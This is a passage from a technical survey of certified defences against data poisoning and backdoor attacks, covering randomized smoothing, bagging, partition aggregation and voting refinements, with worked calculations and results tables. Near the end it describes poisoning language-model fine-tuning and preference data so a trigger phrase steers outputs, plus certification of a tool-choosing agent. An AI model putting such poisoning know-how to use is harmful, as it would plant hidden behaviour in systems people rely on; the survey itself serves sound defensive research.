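This is the same budget divided among r examples, although Weber and colleagues present it as a larger radius that the defender gets by knowing more about the attacker. With 100 poisoned examples, each can carry a pattern only a tenth as long as a single one could.

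### What exactly stays the same

Suppose an attacker takes six images of the digit 1, puts a faint dot on each and labels them 7, planning to put the same dot on a test image later. RAB compares the attacker's training set with one in which the same six images have no dot but are still labelled 7. The certificate proves that the smoothed classifier gives the dotted test image the same label whichever set it is trained on, so the dots in the training images made no difference to that prediction. The prediction may still be wrong because of the six false labels, which are in both sets.

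The certificate also doesn't compare the dotted test image with the undotted one, so it can hold even if the dot alone would make any model classify a 1 as a 7. Certified accuracy doesn't count such errors. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that interfere with the training process itself, as Weber and colleagues note in the published version.

Their general theorem is broader than RAB. It also allows noise on the test input, and would then cover simultaneous changes to the training set and the test input. RAB's stored vectors don't provide this coverage because they are fixed once the models are trained.

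### The size of the budget

On MNIST, Weber and colleagues used σ = 0.5, 1,000 models and an error rate of 0.001. The budget is largest when all 1,000 models vote for the same label. If that label's true share is p, this happens with probability p^1000. The cautious estimate of p1 is the value of p that makes this probability 0.001, which is 0.9931. Then Φ⁻¹(p1) is 2.46, and the budget is 1.23.

That is the l2 length available for the entire training set. It is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, but not two, even if they are in different images. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over all 784 pixels of 60 images (47,040 numbers), each pixel can change by 0.0057, or about 1.4 grey levels out of 255.

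Weber and colleagues also derive a bound for uniform noise, drawn for each feature from an interval of width w. The prediction is safe if

1 − (p1 − p2)/2 < the product, over all features of all examples, of (1 − |change|/w).

Each factor is the share of the noise interval that survives the shift in that feature. If the attacker changes all d features of r examples by the same amount e, the product is (1 − e/w)^(rd). Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − e/w) is close to −e/w when e is small, gives

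e < (w/(rd)) × ln(1/(1 − (p1 − p2)/2)), approximately.

The limit per feature therefore falls as 1/(rd), whereas Gaussian noise gives 1/√(rd). For a fair comparison, uniform noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 has w = 1.73. With a unanimous vote of 1,000 models, the largest change per feature is:

| Features changed | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23 | 0.85 |
| 784 (one MNIST image) | 0.044 | 0.0015 |
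| 47,040 (60 images) | 0.0057 | 0.000025 |
| 47 million (all 60,000 images) | 0.00018 | 0.000000025 |

Uniform noise can't certify even one full pixel flip at this setting. For small changes, it limits the sum of the changes instead of their l2 length, so an attack spread thinly over many features reaches that limit much faster. Kumar and colleagues found the same weakness in uniform noise on a test input, with d in place of rd.

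### RAB's results

Weber and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on a small sample, some of it poisoned: 0.1% of the training data for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which is 60 and 50 images, and 1% for ImageNette. The certificate does not cover the pretrained weights, which have to be clean. The trigger was one pixel in the middle of the image, four pixels, or a fixed noise pattern blended into the whole image, each with an l2 length of 0.1. The ranges below are over the three triggers, and the budget is for a unanimous vote.

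| Data | σ | Models | Largest budget | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, RAB | Certified accuracy, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 1,000 | 1.23 | 92.7–92.9% | 92.6% | 23.1–24.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.49 | 59.4–60.5% | 56.7–56.8% | 24.1–24.5% |
| ImageNette | 0.2 | 200 | 0.37 | 93.0–94.8% | 91.5–91.8% | 9.2–15.9% |

The last column covers only test images on which the attack had succeeded against the undefended model, so ordinary training scores 0%. The RAB models labeled about 40% of these images correctly on MNIST, 43% on CIFAR-10 and 30–39% on ImageNette, whether or not the predictions were certified. Activation clustering, which removes suspicious training examples and offers no guarantee, did better on MNIST (57–64%) and ImageNette (45–54%) but worse on CIFAR-10 (27–31%).

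A trigger of length 0.1 is small. It shifts one pixel by 26 grey levels, or every pixel of an MNIST image by less than one. It's unclear how many poisoned images the certified figures allow for. RAB's inference algorithm divides the budget by √r, where r is the number of poisoned images, but Weber and colleagues give no value of r for these results. Their definition of certified accuracy compares the undivided budget with the length of one trigger, which, read literally, covers a single poisoned image. By my arithmetic from the table, a unanimous vote could cover this trigger in all 60 MNIST images, 24 of the 50 CIFAR-10 images, and 13 ImageNette images.

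Certified accuracy is about the same on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST, although CIFAR-10 has four times as many features. This is weak evidence that the guarantee does not weaken sharply as dimension grows, because the noise levels and tasks also differ. Certified accuracy is lower on ImageNette, but that experiment also used a fifth as many models. Zhang and colleagues later reported stronger backdoor certificates from BagFlip.

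### Flipping pixels and labels

*On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) uses discrete noise to smooth the training features, training labels and test image together, and measures the attack by the number of values changed. This supports the same guarantee as BagFlip's, which is stronger than RAB's, provided that the total number of changed pixels and labels across the training and test data stays within the limit.

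A small experiment used a two-layer neural network and a training set of 100 black-and-white images of the digits 1 and 7. The noise flipped each pixel and label with probability 0.1, so each run flipped about 7,900 of 79,284 values (100 × 784 training pixels, 100 labels and 784 test pixels). After 10,000 runs, the method could certify the correct label for 36% of 1,000 test images against any two changes to these values.

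A short calculation shows why the certificates stop at two. Suppose the attacker changes k values. In the worst case, the base function returns the wrong label only when all k of those positions show the attacker's values. Noise around the original data produces that combination with probability 0.1^k, and noise around the altered data with probability 0.9^k. To reach half the votes after the attack, the wrong label must win a fraction 0.5/0.9^k of these cases, so before the attack it would have had a vote share of ½ × (1/9)^k. (This holds for up to six changes. Beyond that, 0.9^k is below one half.) The defender has to prove that the wrong label's true share is smaller:

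| Changes to certify | Vote share needed | Unanimous runs needed at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 121 |
| 2 | 99.38% | 1,116 |
| 3 | 99.931% | about 10,070 |
| 4 | 99.992% | about 90,600 |

Even if every run agrees, 10,000 runs are slightly too few to certify three changes, and each further change requires nine times as many runs. These numbers don't depend on the 79,284 coordinates. Wang and colleagues concluded that smoothing a training set was feasible in theory but of limited effectiveness with existing methods. For most of their test images, they couldn't certify even two changes, because models trained on 100 images with a tenth of the pixels and labels flipped didn't agree often enough.

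### Noise on the labels alone

Rosenfeld and colleagues smoothed only the labels, to defend against an attacker who flips r of them. The noise then has n coordinates whatever d is. If each label flips with probability q and the winning label has a vote share p, their simplest bound certifies the prediction for

r ≤ ln(1/(4p(1 − p))) / (2(1 − 2q) × ln((1 − q)/q)).

Neither d nor n appears. A tight version, which takes longer to compute, certifies about twice as many flips for the same vote share.

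Their main advance was to avoid sampling. They restrict training to least squares, which fits a linear function to the labels, so the prediction for a test input is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the features. Since the flips are independent, a Chernoff bound (a limit on the probability that a sum of independent random terms strays far from its mean) gives a lower limit on the vote share. The defender computes this limit directly, without training any noisy models, so the certificate holds with certainty.

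This lets the defender use vote shares that sampling could never establish. In a test on 1,800 ImageNet photographs of dogs and fish, with q = 0.0001, the classifier was certifiably correct on 81.3% of test images against 23 flipped labels. An attacker with the same 23 flips could change more than 99% of an undefended network's predictions. With these numbers, the simple bound requires the wrong label's share of the vote to be below about 10^−184, and Rosenfeld and colleagues needed a high-precision arithmetic library to handle such values. On CIFAR-10, with q = 0.12, they certified 50% of test images against 175 flips, and accuracy stayed above chance up to 427 flips, nearly 1% of the training set.

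The number of features can still matter because it can affect the quality of the fit. For CIFAR-10, Rosenfeld and colleagues compressed each image to 128 features, which they learned without labels so that poisoned labels couldn't influence them. They suggest that the method also defends against attacks that alter only the images, since an image altered to no longer fit its label resembles a mislabeled one. The proof doesn't support this, because it treats the features, and therefore the weights in the sum, as fixed. Against label flips, Levine and Feizi report substantially higher certified accuracy from partition aggregation.

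### Whether dimension is to blame

Levine and Feizi attribute the weakness of whole-dataset noise to the curse of dimensionality. The noise has to protect millions of coordinates, and their explanation is right for an attacker who can slightly change every feature, because the length of such an attack grows as √(rd) and the budget doesn't grow with it.

But the budget doesn't shrink as the training set grows, either. At a fixed noise level σ, replacing d with nd lowers neither Kumar and colleagues' l2 ceiling nor Wu and colleagues' ceiling of about 5σ. At σ = 0.5, the second ceiling is about 2.5, roughly twice what 1,000 runs can certify. Flipping one pixel is a change of length 1 whether the training set holds 60 images or 60,000.

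Part of the robustness is lost because r is an l2 budget, which counts every altered feature, whereas poisoning attacks often rewrite whole examples. Completely rewriting one MNIST image is a change of l2 length 28, and rewriting 1% of the training set, or 600 images, is a change of length 686. This mismatch between the norm and the attack would exist even if the defender knew the vote shares exactly.

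The number of runs limits the budget to a multiple of σ, which is 2.46σ for 1,000 runs and 3.2σ for 10,000. A budget of 5σ needs 24 million unanimous votes, which would take 11 years on one processor even at 15 seconds of training per model. Covering one rewritten MNIST image at σ = 0.5 requires a budget of 56σ, which needs more than 10^680 unanimous runs.

The defender could manage both problems by raising σ, which is possible for some learners. One example is a classifier that averages the training examples in each of two equally large classes, subtracts one average from the other to get a direction, and labels a test input by which side of a fixed midpoint it falls on along that direction. Suppose the class averages are a distance D apart and the test input lies exactly at its own class average.

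- Noise on the training set largely cancels in the averages. It shifts each feature of the direction by a random amount with standard deviation 2σ/√n.
- The correct label's vote share comes to Φ(D√n/(2σ)).
- The certified radius with exact vote shares is therefore D√n/2, which is also the true l2 length of the smallest successful attack.

This radius grows with n, although every new example adds d more coordinates to the smoothed input. With D = 5 and n = 10,000, it is 250. At σ = 0.5, 1,000 runs would all vote the same way and certify a radius of only 1.23, so the defender would not learn that the radius is 250. At σ = 100, the vote share is 99.4%, and the same number of runs would certify a radius of around 200, enough to cover about 50 completely rewritten MNIST-sized images. Extra features reduce the radius only if they scatter the test inputs without separating the classes.

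Neural networks tolerate far less noise than this, and I think that is the main reason certificates from whole-dataset noise are so small. In Weber and colleagues' tests on networks trained with DP-SGD (a private training method that adds noise to each update), the effect of doubling the noise depended on the task. On ImageNet photographs with a faint one-pixel trigger, doubling σ from 0.5 to 1 cut clean accuracy from 83.3% to 67.4%. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 fell from 42.7% to 38.9%, even though the largest possible budget had doubled. On an MNIST task with nearly perfect accuracy, doubling σ from 1 to 2 lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, and certified accuracy at a radius of 2 rose from 90.4% to 92.6%.

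Nearest-neighbour classifiers isolate the effect of noise on accuracy, because Weber and colleagues found a way to compute their vote shares exactly. The classifier labels a test input by a vote among the three closest training examples, so noise has little chance to average out. Gaussian noise adds about σ²d to each squared distance, with a random spread of at least σ²√(2d). At σ = 0.5 this spread is 2.7 for a spam dataset with 57 features and 9.9 for MNIST, and a real difference in distance has to stand out against it. Accuracy fell from 98.7% to 98.4% on the spam data and from 83.2% to 77.3% on MNIST. On triggered inputs that had fooled the undefended classifier, certified accuracy was 33–42% for spam and at most 1.6% for MNIST. Dimension does hurt here, but by way of the votes. (Nearest neighbours are also a poor method for raw images to begin with.)

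### Removing the noise before training

If noisy training data are the bottleneck, the defender can try to clean them. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) applies this idea to clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker makes faint changes to some training images and leaves the labels correct. For each vote, the defender adds Gaussian noise to the whole training set, denoises every image with one pass through an off-the-shelf diffusion model, and trains on the result.

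The certificate still holds after denoising, because anything the defender does after adding the noise counts as part of the base function. The radius is again σΦ⁻¹(p1) for the whole dataset. The diffusion model must be trained on data that the attacker couldn't modify. With a fast training pipeline, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models in 1.7 days of processor time. Clean accuracy ranged from 92% at the lowest noise level to 58% at the highest, so large noise still reduces accuracy substantially even with denoising.

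The method worked far better against real attacks than its certificates guarantee. Bullseye Polytope, which attacks models fine-tuned from pretrained weights, succeeded every time without the defence and at most 4% of the time at σ = 0.1, while accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 93.3%. The success rate of Witches' Brew, which targets models trained from scratch, fell from 65–71% to 3–10% at σ = 0.25 when the attacker knew the model. Accuracy at that noise level dropped from 92% to 72%. These results were measured on one or a few trained models and are not guarantees.

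Hong and colleagues call the gap between certificates and attacks extremely large. The attacks altered 500 images by an l2 length of 3.5 to 6.5 each, for a combined length of 78 to 145. A unanimous vote of 10,000 models at 99.9% confidence certifies a length of at most 3.2σ, so even at σ = 1 the certified length is less than a twentieth of the attacks' combined length. Hong and colleagues suggest that current attacks are weaker than they could be or that the certificate is loose, and both could be true. The proof has to hold for the worst possible learning algorithm, and a faint, carefully optimised pattern may be unusually easy to destroy with noise.

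They also describe their provable guarantee as an l-infinity limit of 2, apparently meaning grey levels. That guarantee can hold only if very few images are changed. Changing every feature of one CIFAR-10 image by two grey levels gives an l2 distance of 0.43, and doing the same to 500 images gives 9.7. At σ = 0.25, a unanimous vote certifies this change on only three images.

To recover accuracy, Hong and colleagues tried better starting points for training. One was to train for a few epochs on the raw, possibly poisoned data before switching to the denoised data. This raised accuracy by up to about two percentage points at the higher noise levels. They state that the guarantee still holds, but I don't think it does, because the proof requires that the model learn from the training set only after noise has been added, and the first few epochs use the raw data. Starting from a network pretrained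 on a separate image collection avoids this problem and helped more. In the Witches' Brew tests, it raised accuracy from 71.9% to 79.0% at σ = 0.25 and from 46.0% to 67.7% at σ = 0.5.

Hong and colleagues do not claim certified robustness to backdoor attacks, since those also alter the test input. RAB's weaker guarantee would still hold for their method, because it concerns one fixed triggered input under two training sets.

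In later work, *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies the approach to text, where the attacker may have poisoned the pretrained model, and adds noise to both the fine-tuning data and the test input. Another later paper, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, adds Gaussian noise to the test input but not to the training features. Its randomness on the training side comes from DP-SGD or from the way the data are partitioned, so the limit on that side counts the examples that the attacker adds or removes, regardless of how many features of each one the attacker has changed.

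## Voting ensembles that count poisoned examples

Voting ensembles can provide a certificate without adding noise. If each base model trains on a small share of the data, a poisoned example can affect only the models trained on it. The defender assumes the attacker controls those models' votes and counts the votes of the rest. The proof doesn't depend on the number of features d, because the attacker may change a poisoned example in any way.

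Against an attacker who rewrites whole examples, voting ensembles can certify far larger changes than methods that add noise to the training set. A certificate for 100 poisoned MNIST images covers changes with a combined l2 length of up to 280, whereas RAB's largest budget on MNIST was 1.23. But if the attacker changes one pixel by one grey level in every training image, the combined length is only 0.96, which RAB's budget covers. A voting ensemble counts that attack as 60,000 poisoned examples, so it can't certify any predictions against it.

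### Partition aggregation

Levine and Feizi's method has three steps.

1. A hash function computes a number from each training example, and the remainder after division by T decides which of the T parts the example joins. For images, the number is simply the sum of the pixel values.
2. The defender trains one model on each part.
3. The models vote on the test input. Ties go to the label that comes first in a fixed order.

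The hash of an example depends only on that example, so inserting or removing one changes only one part and leaves the other T − 1 unchanged. If training always produces the same model from the same set of examples, the models trained on those T − 1 parts are also unchanged, so at most one vote changes. Altering an example removes the old version and inserts the new one, usually into a different part, so two votes can change. Even a one-pixel edit has this effect, because it changes the sum of the pixel values.

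The proof fails if anything else carries information from one part to another. Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part before training and fix the random seeds. They also had to correct the training code they started from, which normalised images with constants computed from the whole training set, so one poisoned image could have influenced every model.

Suppose T = 250 and the votes are 180 for the leading label, 40 for the runner-up and 30 for other labels. The attacker's best move is to turn a vote for the leader into a vote for the runner-up, which cuts the lead of 140 by two. Moving one of the 30 other votes to the runner-up cuts it by only one. After 70 of the best moves, both labels have 110 votes, so the certified radius is 70 insertions or removals if the tie rule favours the leader and 69 if it favours the runner-up. That covers 35 or 34 replaced examples respectively,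 since each replacement is one removal and one insertion.

In general, the radius is the lead, minus one vote if the tie rule favours the rival, divided by two and rounded down. It cannot exceed T/2. Computing it takes a subtraction and a division, however many features the data have.

Against backdoor attacks, the certificate has the same limitation as RAB's: it doesn't help if the trigger alone fools a cleanly trained ensemble.

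### Bagging

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved a similar guarantee for models that each train on m examples drawn at random with replacement. Here a poisoned example may reach many models or none, so the proof works with probabilities. If the attacker replaces r of the n examples, one draw misses all the poisoned ones with probability 1 − r/n, and a whole sample misses them with probability

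q = (1 − r/n)^m.

Samples without a poisoned example are equally likely before and after the attack, and models trained on them vote as they did before. Only the remaining share of the vote, 1 − q, can change. At worst, all of it supported the leading label before the attack and supports the runner-up afterwards. The leader's share then falls from p1 to p1 − (1 − q), and the runner-up's rises from p2 to p2 + (1 − q). The leader stays ahead if

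(1 − r/n)^m > 1 − (p1 − p2)/2.

If the vote is unanimous, the right-hand side is one half. For m = 100, r/n must then stay below 1 − 0.5^(1/100), which is 0.69%, or 414 of the 60,000 MNIST images. Above that fraction, more than half of all samples contain a poisoned example.

In practice the ceiling is slightly lower, because the defender estimates the vote shares from a finite number of models. Jia and colleagues train 1,000 models and divide a total error rate of 0.1% among all 10,000 test images and 10 labels, so that all the certificates hold simultaneously with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 1,000 models agree, the defender can only certify that the true vote share is at least 98.2%. With m = 100, that lowers the ceiling to 0.66%, or 393 images. Beyond that, certified accuracy is zero, however accurate the models are.

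Jia and colleagues also derive separate limits for attackers who only insert or only remove examples. With m = 100 and a lead of 50 percentage points on MNIST, the certificate covers 172 replacements, 243 insertions or 414 removals. Removals are the weakest attack because any sample that can be drawn after a removal could also be drawn before it, so a unanimous vote stays unanimous.

The certificate is tight, meaning that for any larger r, there is a learning algorithm with the same vote shares, and a set of r poisoned examples, for which the leader loses or ties. This assumes that the vote shares could occur together, and the proof ignores a tiny rounding term. The worst-case algorithm switches to the wrong label whenever its sample contains a poisoned example, while a real network's prediction may not change until the sample contains several.

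On MNIST with m = 100, Jia and colleagues certify 91.1% of test images against 100 poisoned examples. About 15% of the training subsamples contain at least one of the 100, so the leading label needs a little over 65% of the vote. On the digits 1 and 7 alone, with m = 50, they certify 96.95% against 50 poisoned examples. Randomly flipping features and labels throughout the training set certified 0% in the same test. That method's radius is a number of changed values, so Jia and colleagues divided it by 785 (784 pixels and one label) to convert it to whole images. In this comparison, the dimension of the data reduces the noise method's certified radius but not bagging's.

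CIFAR-10 is much harder. Jia and colleagues use m = 500 on it, which limits the radius to 69 of 50,000 examples even with exact, unanimous votes. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) report in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* that bagging and its close variants have certified accuracy below 40% at 10 poisoned examples and below 25% at 20. Partition aggregation reaches about 46% and 34%, and its certificates have no probability of error. The attack models differ somewhat, but both cover inserted examples.

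### The price of small training sets

When all the models in a bagging ensemble agree, the ensemble can tolerate poisoning of at most about 0.69/m of the training data, where m is the number of examples used to train each model. On MNIST, reducing m from 1,000 to 100 to 30 raises this limit from 41 images to 414 to 1,370. But a model trained on 30 images makes more mistakes, so the votes are far from unanimous.

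Partition aggregation has the same trade-off, since a larger T means smaller parts. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results, and its last column shows the number of insertions or removals at which certified accuracy is 50%. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

| Data | T | Examples per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the ensemble | Ceiling, T/2 | Radius at 50% certified accuracy |
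|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 600 | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 1,500 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 25 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 125 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | 500 | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 25 | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 50 | 4 |

On MNIST, multiplying the number of models by 2.5 raised the radius by only 14%. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, adding models made it smaller.

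A variant for label-flipping attacks shows how much the certificates depend on the accuracy of the base models. If the attacker can change only labels, every model can safely learn from all the images without their labels and use only the labels from its own part. On CIFAR-10 with T = 1,000, this raised the accuracy of a single model from 23.2% to 75.8%, and half the test images then had a certificate against 392 flipped labels. Levine and Feizi also assign images to parts by their position in a sorted list that ignores labels, so a flipped label changes one vote instead of two.

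Training many models need not take longer than training one. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested partition aggregation on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Computation in a typical network grows with the square of its layer width, so they divided the width by √T, where T is the number of models. Training sixteen narrow models took 2.9 hours in total, against 5.3 hours for one wide model. Labelling 50,000 test images took 78 seconds instead of 14, because the narrowest networks do not get the full speed-up from their reduced width.

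The amount of data is a harder limit. With 16 models, the radius can't exceed eight insertions or removals among 1.28 million images. Wang and Feizi find that the number of models a dataset can support without losing accuracy is roughly its size divided by the number of examples the task requires. Extra features can therefore lower the maximum radius if they make the task need more data. According to the lethal dose conjecture of Wang and colleagues, partition aggregation with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

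The malware attack by Severi and colleagues altered 6,000 of 600,000 records, or 1%. Tolerating that many would require training each model on very few records. Even with unanimous votes, bagging could tolerate 6,000 replaced records only if each model trained on a sample of at most 68 records (m ≤ 68). Partition aggregation would need at least 24,000 models, each trained on about 25 records.

### What the count wastes

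Severi and colleagues' attacker changed only 8 of 2,351 features in each record, but a voting ensemble's certificate counts poisoned records, regardless of how many features change in each. A bagging certificate for 414 MNIST images holds even if the attacker changes all 324,576 of their pixels, but it doesn't cover an attacker who changes one pixel in each of 415 images.

Bagging's certificate is tight, so a better analysis of the same votes cannot recover this loss. In the worst case, altering one pixel of a training image affects the learner as much as replacing the whole image. To certify more robustness against small changes, a defender has to assume something about the learner or make small changes hard for it to detect. Zhang and colleagues do the latter by adding random feature flips to bagging.

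### Counting votes more carefully

Other improvements keep the same attack model but use more information about the votes. Finite aggregation, which Wang, Levine and Feizi introduced in their paper on improved certified defences, lets each example reach several models. For example, the defender can split the data into 800 parts and train 800 models on 16 parts each. Each model still trains on one fiftieth of the data, and each example still reaches one fiftieth of the models, as in partition aggregation with T = 50, but that fiftieth is now 16 models instead of one.

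The models in such a group usually disagree. Suppose 10 of the 16 vote for the leader, 2 for the runner-up and 4 for other labels. An attacker who controls all 16 can reduce the lead by 2 × 10 + 4 = 24 votes, compared with 32 if all 16 had voted for the leader. In partition aggregation, the attacker can pick parts whose only model votes for the leader and reduce the lead by the full 2 votes each time. The certificate for finite aggregation calculates how much an attacker could reduce the lead through each small part, then adds up the largest reductions until the lead is gone.

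As the number of overlapping models grows without limit, finite aggregation becomes a form of bagging in which each example joins each sample independently. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why bagging certifies less in practice. Bagging's certificate is tight given the vote shares, but it does not use information about which examples influenced which votes.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses the models that vote for neither of the top two labels. After an ordinary first round, every model votes for whichever of the two leading labels it scores higher. In the earlier case of 180 votes to 40, if 20 of the 30 remaining models prefer the leader and 10 the runner-up, the second round ends 200 to 50. The attacker then needs to change 75 votes to tie, instead of 70.

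The certificate also has to rule out less direct attacks. The attacker could push two other labels past the leader in the first round, which would keep the leader out of the run-off. Or the attacker could take votes from the runner-up, so that it is replaced by a label that could more easily beat the leader. Rezaei and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the number of changes each attack requires and take the smallest.

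The table shows the largest improvements on each dataset. The baseline is partition aggregation for the first three rows and finite aggregation for the others.

| Refinement | Data | Share of data per model | Insertions or removals | Certified accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite aggregation | MNIST | 1/1,200 | 300 | 77.1% | 80.2% |
| Finite aggregation | CIFAR-10 | 1/50 | 10 | 46.4% | 50.3% |
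| Finite aggregation | GTSRB | 1/100 | 15 | 30.2% | 35.0% |
| Run-off election | MNIST | 1/1,200 | 500 | 32.0% | 36.8% |
| Run-off election | CIFAR-10 | 1/250 | 50 | 15.8% | 20.5% |
| Run-off election | GTSRB | 1/100 | 25 | 19.8% | 23.4% |

For the results in the first three rows, finite aggregation required training 32 times as many models as partition aggregation. A run-off needs no extra training, and adding one to plain partition aggregation improved certified accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points on MNIST, 3.1 on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on GTSRB. On CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, training the partition aggregation models took about 3 hours, compared with 47 for finite aggregation with 16 times as many models. The run-off slightly lowers ordinary accuracy, because a model whose first choice was neither finalist may not distinguish well between them.

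Rezaei and colleagues also report a much larger gain, from 19.9% to 47.6% on CIFAR-10 at 20 changes, but most of it comes from training 32 models on each part with different random seeds and averaging their scores, which makes each vote more reliable. Adding a run-off to this stronger ensemble contributed at most 3.7 points on CIFAR-10. The 47.6% result also looks unusual, since the same method with 16 models per part reached only 27.5%, and going from 16 to 32 models made almost no difference on GTSRB with 50 parts.

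### Hash bagging and whole test sets

Jia and colleagues certify an ideal vote over every possible random sample, in which all training examples have equal influence. They use the trained models only to estimate that vote. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead certifies the vote of the trained models themselves, and finds that random sampling is then a serious weakness.

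With 50 samples of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each, an image appears in one sample on average, but by chance about 24 of the 50,000 images appear in six or more. An attacker who poisons five of those can reach more than half of the models. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, ordinary bagging had a certified accuracy of 0% at five insertions or removals.

Hash bagging avoids these influential examples. One hash function divides the data into n/m parts of about m examples each. If the defender wants more than n/m models, a different hash function divides the same data again. An inserted or removed example can then affect only one model per hash function. When T × m = n, one hash function is enough and the method is the same as partition aggregation. At the same attack size on CIFAR-10, hash bagging raised certified accuracy from 0% to 58.6%. Accuracy without an attack was about the same for the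 two sampling methods.

Chen and colleagues also certify a whole test set at once. Certified accuracy normally adds up separate guarantees, as if the attacker could poison different examples for each test input, but a real attacker must use one poisoned training set for all of them. If the attacker's budget is enough to change either of two predictions but not both, separate certificates give a certified accuracy of 0% on the pair, even though at least one prediction will stay unchanged.

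The collective certificate finds the largest number of predictions that a single attack can change. Chen and colleagues write this as an integer program, with one yes-or-no variable for each model that the attacker might corrupt. On a dataset of electricity prices with 20 models and one changed example, certifying each prediction separately left 142 of 10,000 predictions open to change, but the collective certificate showed that no single attack could change more than 85.

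Solving the program exactly is NP-hard, so for image data Chen and colleagues divide the test set into groups, solve each group separately and add up the worst cases. On CIFAR-10 with 50 models and 10 changes, this raised certified accuracy from 47.1% to 51.1%. A collective certificate doesn't show which predictions are safe, so it is little help to someone who needs a guarantee for one file.

### Certificates for generated text

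A language model generates each token (a word or part of a word) based on the tokens before it, so one changed token can alter everything that follows. There are also far too many possible answers for a simple vote among them. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts partition aggregation to this setting by splitting the fine-tuning data into parts, training a copy of the model on each, and having the copies vote on every token. A poisoned training example counts once, whatever its length. The guarantee assumes that the original pretrained model is clean.

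An answer is called stable if no attack within the limit can change any of its tokens, and valid if no such attack can produce a specified harmful output. Stability is often more than the user needs, because even a harmless rewording violates it.

For stability, the radius of each token is half the lead, as before, and the smallest radius among the tokens applies to the whole answer. For validity, the radius depends on how many votes the attacker must move to put one particular token first. Suppose 20 models cast 12 votes for the leading token, 5 for the runner-up, 1 for a harmful target and 2 for others. The attacker can make the runner-up win by 9 to 8 by moving four votes from the leading token, but must move six to put the target ahead by 7 to 6.

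Ghitu and Wicker's printed formula for the validity radius appears to contain an error. In this example it gives 7, which is the target's final number of votes, not the number that have to switch to it. The formula overstates the guarantee by roughly the number of votes the target already has. The problem disappears for phrases that no model would produce, but it could be large for a popular alternative.

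To certify that the ensemble won't write a harmful phrase, Ghitu and Wicker feed it the beginning of the phrase and test whether an attack could force the next token. This is slow because all the models have to vote before any of them can continue. Instead, the models can each write several tokens alone and then vote on complete phrases. With five-token phrases, checking validity takes a fifth as much computation and gives similar guarantees. Longer phrases split the vote among slightly different wordings, which weakens the certificate.

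Their main experiments used three small models, trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers that Anthropic had collected to make assistants helpful and harmless. With T = 20, no radius based on a simple majority can exceed 10. The table gives the share of prompts whose first token has a certificate. The collective version considers 100 prompts together, like Chen and colleagues' method.

| Guarantee for the first token | Changed examples | OLMo-1B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen1.5-4B |
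|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, majority vote | 1 | 94.6% | 86.3% | 91.8% |
| Stable, majority vote | 9 | 45.5% | 9.6% | 22.5% |
| Stable, run-off election | 9 | 62.0% | 42.4% | 53.9% |
| Valid | 5 | 99.1% | 98.5% | 95.6% |
| Valid | 9 | 54.8% | 26.2% | 38.6% |
| Valid, collective | 9 | 99.0% | 95.5% | 92.6% |

Guarantees for longer passages are weaker. With a majority vote, the stable part of an answer averages about six tokens when one example is changed and half a token or less when nine are changed. Validity extends further, to between 20 and 25 tokens with one changed example and 8 or 9 tokens with nine. The collective version keeps validity above 21 tokens with nine changed examples.

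Ghitu and Wicker also certified an agent that chooses among 150 software tools. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on each. The median validity radius was 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data. This is almost the maximum of 250 and requires nearly all the models to choose the same tool. The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 for a single model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble up to six times faster, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median radius to 163.

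The ensembles also resisted an attack far larger than their certificates cover, with enough poisoned data to reach every model in an ensemble. Ghitu and Wicker altered about 10% of the preference data so that a trigger phrase would make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla. For OLMo-1B at the higher of two randomness settings, the Tesla attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against the ensemble of 20.

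## Bagging combined with random feature flips

BagFlip extends bagging by randomly flipping features in every sampled training example, so a feature the attacker changed looks much like one the noise changed. Zhang and colleagues designed it for features that take only a few values, and they round other data first. They reduce each MNIST pixel to black or white and each CIFAR-10 feature to one of four values.

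### The sampling step

1. The defender draws m training examples at random with replacement, as in bagging.
2. Each feature of each drawn example keeps its value with probability ρ. Otherwise it switches to one of its other possible values, all equally likely.
3. The defender trains a model on the result.
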